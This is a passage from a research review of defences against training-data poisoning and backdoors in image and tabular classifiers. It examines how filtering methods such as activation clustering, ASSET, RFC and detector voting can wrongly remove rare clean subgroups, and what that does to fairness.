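The fairness score in the table is disparate impact, which is the lower of the model's positive prediction rates for women and men divided by the higher. A score of 1 means the rates are equal. Each cell gives the result without sanitising, then with it.

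| Dataset and fairness method | Fairness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Fairness Constraints | 0.794 → 0.560 | 61.2% → 64.5% |
| COMPAS, Label Bias Correction | 0.838 → 0.869 | 67.1% → 64.6% |
| COMPAS, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.813 → 0.820 | 57.0% → 57.3% |
| AdultCensus, Fairness Constraints | 0.741 → 0.821 | 80.1% → 78.0% |
| AdultCensus, Label Bias Correction | 0.760 → 0.762 | 79.2% → 78.8% |
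| AdultCensus, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.755 → 0.834 | 56.3% → 64.7% |

Sanitising raised the fairness score in five of the six cases and accuracy in three. Only Adversarial Debiasing improved on both measures. The largest change in fairness was a drop from 0.794 to 0.560. Roh and colleagues conclude that removing poison first and then bias does not work very well, and they propose a method that does both at once.

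This is weak evidence that sanitising itself is unfair. Sanitising the data and then training an ordinary model with no fairness method improved both fairness and accuracy on both datasets. On COMPAS, the fairness score rose from 0.454 to 0.575 and accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. The problem seems to come from combining sanitising with a fairness method. Many of the differences in the table could also be noise. The researchers repeated the runs only for their own method, whose fairness score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.07 on AdultCensus. If the other methods vary as much, the drop to 0.560 is real, but most of the other changes in fairness are too small to interpret.

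The fairness score also measures something different from worst-group accuracy. After sanitising, the Fairness Constraints model scored 0.821 on AdultCensus because it predicted a high income at similar rates for women (6.5%) and men (5.3%). In the test data, 11% of the women and 32% of the men had a high income. The model missed most high earners of both sexes, recognising 38% of the women and only 14% of the men.

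These results also do not show whose clean records were down-weighted. All of the poison was in the records of one sex, so even a perfect filter would remove records of that sex only. The useful comparison is therefore between the clean records of women and those of men.

For text, the closest study is *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which examines filters that remove harmful content from language model training data. It looked up the people named in the sentences that the filters flagged and compared their occupations across demographic groups. It concludes that the filters make some very specific categories of people even less represented. But these filters look for toxic language, and a poison filter might remove quite different sentences.

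In medicine, *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) simulated an attack on lung-cancer predictions from CT scans by flipping the labels of only one sex. As the share of flipped labels grew, the gap between the sexes in the model's error rates rose almost to its maximum of 1. Removing information about sex from the scan data beforehand kept the gap below 0.05. The study did not test filtering out the flipped records, so it has no data on how many correctly labelled patients of either sex a filter would have removed.

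## Ways to spare rare clean data, and how well they work

Most of the filters described so far delete examples based on a score. A defender can first look for other evidence, such as how a model trained without the suspect examples would label them, how they compare with trusted data, which group they belong to, or whether a second detector also flags them. The defender can also keep the suspect examples but treat them differently. Researchers have mostly judged these remedies by detection rates, overall accuracy or fairness, so there is little direct evidence on how many minority examples each one saves.

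### Retraining without the suspect cluster

The retraining test that Chen and colleagues propose for activation clustering works as follows. The defender trains a new model on everything except the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of examples that get their original label back, and let p be the number that get the most common other label. The defender keeps the cluster if

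l/p > T,

and treats it as poison if the ratio is below T. The default for T is 1. The idea is that a model that has never seen the trigger will recognise a poisoned "speed limit" sign as the stop sign it really is.

The test separated poisoned from clean clusters in every case Chen and colleagues tried. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones between 3.54 and 315.5. Some of these scores don't match the percentages published beside them, so the exact values are doubtful, but the gap is wide.

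However, the clean clusters each held between 30% and 70% of their class, so the new model still had plenty of similar examples to learn from. Even then, it correctly labeled only 57% of the removed cluster in one class and 62% in another. If the clustering isolates a small subgroup completely, removing that cluster leaves no similar examples in the training data. Without the 56 waterbirds on land, a network can learn to associate land with landbirds, and it would then label most of the removed pictures "landbird". The test would classify them as poison, with landbirds as the source class.

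Results from CelebA suggest that this could easily happen. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network classified 41.1% of its worst group correctly, even though its training data included examples from that group. Because there were only two labels, the other 58.9% all received the same wrong label, so l/p would be about 0.70. A network trained without that group would probably do worse.

The retraining test also has a more general problem. It is close to Feldman and Zhang's memorisation value applied to a whole cluster, so the clean clusters that fail it are those a model gets right only by training on them. Removing these clusters therefore harms the model most.

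Lowering the threshold, T, might spare some rare clean data. A T of 0.3 would still have caught every poisoned cluster in the published tests, and it would spare a group that scored 0.70. Nobody appears to have tried this on real subgroups.

Keeping half of the suspect cluster in the training data would not solve the problem. The new model could learn about a clean subgroup from that half and recognise the other half, but it could learn a trigger in the same way, so both kinds of cluster would pass.

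The test can also miss correctly labeled poison, such as the slightly altered pictures in a gradient-matching attack. A model trained without those pictures would probably still label them correctly, so the defender would put them back.

### Comparing suspects with trusted data

Confusion training, described earlier, uses trusted pictures with random wrong labels to stop a network from fitting ordinary clean data. Another method mentioned earlier uses trusted pictures without needing any labels for them. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, push a network in opposite directions on trusted and suspect data:

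1. Take a batch of trusted pictures and adjust the network so that its scores for the different labels become nearly equal.
2. Take a batch from the suspect dataset and pick out the pictures that look most like poison.
3. Adjust the network to raise its loss on those pictures.
4. Repeat these steps many times, then flag the training examples with unusually high losses.

In the second step, a small extra network learns to tell the suspect batch from the trusted one. Poison appears only in the suspect batch, so the network can classify it with more confidence than clean pictures, which appear in both.

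To set the final threshold, the method sorts all the losses, fits a normal distribution to the lower half, and flags examples whose losses are too far above it. If clean losses followed a standard normal distribution, this rule would flag the clean examples with about the highest 1% of losses, even with no poison present.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET and confusion training against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, giving both methods the same 1,000 trusted pictures. On average, ASSET caught 95.8% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1.49% of the clean pictures, while confusion training caught 83.5% and wrongly flagged 5.03%. The whole difference in detection comes from one attack, which adds almost invisible noise to 25 pictures and leaves their labels correct. ASSET caught 92% of that poison and confusion training caught none. On the other six attacks, confusion training caught slightly more than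 ASSET, 97.5% against 96.4%.

These false-positive rates are hard to rely on. Two other research groups measured rates of about 35% for ASSET on CIFAR-10. Even in the original tests, the rate reached 8.09% under one attack, or about 3,600 clean pictures wrongly flagged.

Deleting a small share of clean data can also lower accuracy more than the share suggests. When Qi and colleagues ran confusion training on clean CIFAR-10 with 2,000 trusted pictures, it deleted 2.2% of the data, and the retrained model's accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 94.1% without filtering. With 250 trusted pictures it deleted 12.5%, yet accuracy was almost the same, at 92.1%. STRIP deleted 10.3%, and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The number of deletions therefore doesn't explain these losses. They may depend on which classes the deleted pictures come from, because confusion training deletes only from classes it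 flags as possibly poisoned. If all of the 2.2% came from one class, that class would have lost about 22% of its pictures.

### What a small trusted set leaves out

A small trusted set may contain very few examples of a rare group. The next table shows how many a random set would contain on average, and the chance that it would contain none.

| Group's share of clean data | 250 trusted pictures | 1,000 trusted pictures | 2,000 trusted pictures |
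|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 (8%) | 10 (under 0.1%) | 20 (under 0.1%) |
| 0.5% | 1.3 (29%) | 5 (0.7%) | 10 (under 0.1%) |
| 0.1% | 0.3 (78%) | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) |

ASSET can treat a group missing from the trusted set like poison. The group's pictures appear only in the suspect batches, so the extra network can learn to pick them out, and nothing in the first step keeps their loss low.

Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that poison can be separated from clean data. If poisoned and clean examples never coincide, the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is 1, so the lowest possible detection error, ½(1 − TV), is zero. A perfect detector therefore exists, but a defender would need to know the clean distribution to build it. A sample of 1,000 pictures would contain, on average, only one example from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, which is too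 few to learn much about that group.

The risk to a rare group probably depends on what makes it unusual. A waterbird on land combines two things that are common in the trusted set, waterbirds and land backgrounds. Confusion training would disrupt what the network has learned about both, so it might spare these pictures even if the trusted set contained no waterbird on land. A rare traffic sign with a symbol found nowhere else would not be protected this way. Neither paper reports removal rates by group in its main results, so this is a guess.

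The defender could improve the trusted set by including perhaps 50 examples from every known group. This would require group labels for a thousand or so pictures instead of the whole dataset. Groups that nobody has listed would still be at risk.

A poison-free trusted set is also hard to get. Pan and colleagues drew theirs at random from the benchmark's own test set, which guarantees a good match with the clean training data. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label their own photographs, but these might look quite different from pictures scraped from the web, which could make ordinary web pictures seem suspicious.

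Alternatively, a defender could build the trusted set by drawing pictures at random from the suspect dataset and inspecting them. If 1% of the dataset were poisoned, a draw of 1,000 would include about ten poisoned pictures. At the 0.05% used in the attack with invisible noise, the draw would still have a 39% chance of including at least one, and a person couldn't see the noise. Any poison in the trusted set makes the detector treat the trigger as normal.

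Qi and colleagues also cite work by Zeng and colleagues on automatically extracting a small clean subset from a poisoned dataset, which could save a lot of inspection. But if the selection favours typical examples because they are the safest choices, the trusted set will contain fewer minority examples than a random one.

### Filtering within each subgroup

If the defender knows which group each example belongs to, a filter can compare waterbirds on land with one another instead of with all waterbirds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, do this in a method called Robust Fair Classification (RFC), which they built for records about people. A subgroup here is a combination of a label and a sensitive attribute, such as women with high incomes. Each round works as follows:

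1. For each subgroup, subtract the subgroup's average from its records and find the direction along which they vary most.
2. Propose two sets for deletion, one from each end of that direction. Each contains at most 10% of the subgroup.
3. For each proposed set, train a fair classifier on all of the remaining data.
4. Score each classifier on clean validation data, and permanently delete the set whose removal gave the best score.

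The validation score is the classifier's accuracy minus three times any unfairness between groups above a chosen tolerance. A deletion that raises accuracy by one point but pushes unfairness half a point further over the tolerance would therefore lower the score.

The invented class from the discussion of spectral scores shows why this can help. A spectral filter that deleted 7.5% of that class removed all 200 members of a distant clean subgroup and missed most of the 500 poisoned examples. If the filter instead deletes 7.5% of each subgroup, and the poisoned examples have the same attribute as the ordinary ones, it catches essentially all of the poison and removes only 15 examples from the small subgroup.

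But attackers can choose the attribute as well as the label. If they record the 500 poisoned examples as members of the small subgroup, 71% of that subgroup will be poison. The average moves towards the poison, and the filter deletes 52 clean examples and no poisoned ones. RFC has some protection against this reversal because it proposes deleting the two ends separately. One end would contain clean examples and the other poison, and the validation data could show which deletion helps. Removing all 500 poisoned examples would take about 12 rounds. With two labels and two groups, each round means training at least eight classifiers, so the total would be around 100 classifiers.

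Xu and colleagues prove a result about when the scores favour deleting poison. Suppose a subgroup has K clean records for every poisoned one, the clean records have a variance of at most σ² in any direction, and the centres of the two sets lie γσ apart. The poison then has a higher average squared score if

γ² > (K + 1)²/(K − 1).

When poison makes up 5% of the subgroup, K is 19 and the centres have to be about 4.7σ apart. The result holds only when K is above 1, and the required distance grows without limit as K approaches 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a subgroup that is half poison or more.

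The next table gives results for the AdultCensus income data, with poison equal to 15% of the clean training data. The poison comes from F-Attack, which adds records chosen to damage classifiers trained to be fair. SEVER is an existing filter that applies a spectral score to each example's gradient. Each cell gives accuracy, then a fairness score, which is 1 minus the difference between the shares of high-earning women and high-earning men that the model correctly classifies.

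| Attack | No defence | SEVER | RFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 0.963 | 81.2%, 0.960 | 81.1%, 0.959 |
| F-Attack, poison recorded as women | 68.6%, 0.953 | 76.5%, 0.952 | 80.0%, 0.963 |
| F-Attack, poison recorded as men | 77.5%, 0.779 | 75.5%, 0.909 | 79.5%, 0.947 |
| F-Attack, poison kept near a subgroup's centre | 78.8%, 0.760 | 76.5%, 0.927 | 80.2%, 0.945 |

RFC had the best accuracy and fairness in all three attacks shown. Xu and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to get past a filter that looks for records far from their subgroup's centre. Across all 14 poisoned versions of the dataset, RFC's accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 81.1%. Its fairness fell slightly short of the 0.95 target in four of them.

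On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, the gains were much smaller. Averaged over 14 poisoned versions, accuracy was 66.7% with RFC and 65.5% with no defence, and the fairness score was 0.850 with RFC and 0.839 without. The main tables don't show the spread between runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

In the COMPAS tests, Xu and colleagues compared white, African-American and Hispanic defendants, but they added no poison to the Hispanic group because it was much smaller than the others. The tests therefore omit the case where a small subgroup would be most exposed. They also don't report how many clean records RFC deleted from each group, so its good fairness scores are only indirect evidence that it spares minorities.

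The validation step depends on having enough clean records from every group. If a group has only 20 people with a positive label in the validation data, each one changes the model's measured recognition rate by five percentage points. The score gives triple weight to unfairness beyond the tolerance, so one person can move it by up to 15 points, and chance could then decide which set RFC deletes.

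RFC may also delete data that it should keep. Xu and colleagues say they test whether removing a set improves performance, but in every round their pseudocode deletes the set whose removal gives the best score, even if deleting nothing would score higher. On clean data, RFC would still remove part of some subgroup in each round. A rule that stops when no deletion improves the score would be easy to add.

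The method needs a group label for every training record, so defenders who cannot collect those labels cannot use it. Xu and colleagues tested it only on linear models and left neural networks for future work.

### Requiring detectors to agree

A defender can spare clean data by removing only the examples that two filters both flag. If one filter wrongly flags 5% of clean examples and the other 4%, and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.2% of clean examples. But the defender also catches less poison, about 86% if the filters catch 95% and 90% on their own.

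Tamang tested a rule that flags an example only if activation clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In the one run he reports in detail, on chest X-rays, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. The combined rule also flagged no clean images, but it caught only 61.7% of the poisoned ones.

This is a poor test of whether agreement between detectors works in general, because clustering had made no mistakes for the second detector to correct. The loss came from the 10% spectral limit, which was too low for the attacked class.

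On clean CIFAR-10, some pictures also met the agreement rule in both training runs where clustering raised false alarms. Tamang doesn't say how many. If all the false alarms in a run came from one class, the rule could have flagged at most 500 pictures, while clustering alone flagged 1,731 in one run and 1,499 in the other.

These two detectors are not independent, which is a problem for rare groups. They use the same representations, and both respond to a small set of examples that lies far from the rest of its class. In the invented class above, each method flags all 200 members of the clean subgroup, so requiring agreement would save none of them. Pairing a spectral score with a method that uses trusted data might work better, because the two rely on different assumptions.

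A defender could also train the same network several times and delete only the examples that most runs flag. Nobody appears to have tested this, but in Tamang's published counts for clean CIFAR-10, three of the five runs flagged nothing. No picture can therefore have received more than two flags, and a rule requiring three would have deleted no clean data.

The voting rule would also have caught most of the poisoned pictures, assuming that they were the same in all five runs. A poisoned picture escapes only if at least three of the five runs miss it, so if the average true-positive rate is t, the share that escapes is at most 5(1 − t)/3. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, t was 96.0%, so the rule would have caught at least 93%. With 1% poison, t was 91.6%, so it would have caught at least 86%.

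Requiring every run to agree would be much riskier, because detection can vary widely between runs. When Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering against the blended-image attack, it caught an average of 65.6% of the poison, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Those figures fit two runs that caught about 98% and one that caught nothing. In that case, requiring two flags out of three would have caught nearly all of the poison, while requiring three would have caught none.

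Voting requires a separate training run for each vote, and it removes only mistakes that change from run to run. If a network separates a rare subgroup from the rest of its class every time it trains, every run will flag that subgroup.

### Keeping the suspects

A defender can give suspects less weight in training instead of deleting them. If every suspect gets a tenth of the normal weight, a clean group of 56 counts as 5.6 examples instead of none, and 250 poisoned pictures count as 25. This might stop a simple backdoor. Pan and colleagues found that more than 30 leftover poisoned pictures could still give attack success rates above 30%, though the number an attack needs varies. However, a large network that trains for long enough can fit every example, even those with low weight, so the protection may fade during training.

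Downweighting has had mixed results, as tests of the sanitising step in *FR-Train* showed. Giving minority examples extra weight afterwards can undo the protection against poison, because the methods used to find those examples also select poisoned ones.

Relabelling is another option. Once Chen and colleagues have identified a poisoned cluster, they give its examples the label of the class they came from and continue training the existing model. The pictures still contain the trigger, so the model learns to ignore it. On MNIST with 33% poison, this took 14 epochs on the relabelled examples alone, while retraining from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset. Error rates for the digits fell from 31–35% to 0–1.6%.

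Relabelling saves less time than these figures suggest if the new labels come from the retraining test, because that test already requires training a second model. Relabelling a clean cluster is also riskier than deleting it. If the test mistook waterbirds on land for poisoned landbirds, relabelling would teach the model that they are landbirds.

A person looking at the same cluster would probably see the mistake at once. To make such checks quick, Chen and colleagues suggest summarizing a cluster as an average of all its pictures or a mosaic of small copies. For a cluster of poisoned pictures labelled as speed-limit signs, the mosaic shows stop signs with a yellow note on them. They also tried the idea on film reviews, where the attacker had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. An automatic summary of the main topics in the suspect cluster of 479 reviews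 listed the signature first, followed by words such as "good" and "fun". Chen and colleagues offer these as illustrations and did not measure how often people checking clusters reach the right decision.

Reviewing clusters takes far less work than reviewing single examples, because a reviewer can check ten randomly chosen members of each cluster. If at least half of a cluster is visibly poisoned, the chance that all ten look clean is less than one in 1,000. If a filter flags scattered examples, someone has to look at each one. At five seconds per picture, the 1,731 false alarms in Tamang's worst clean run would take about two and a half hours. At 30 seconds per document, the 50,000 clean documents flagged in the earlier web-text example would take more than 400 hours. A defender with less time could review only the flagged examples from rare classes or known small groups, where a wrong deletion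 does the most harm.

Human review works best on poison that has a visibly wrong label. It offers little protection against invisible noise on correctly labelled pictures, and a reviewer cannot tell whether an attacker added a set of photographs of cats in hats or the set was already in the data.
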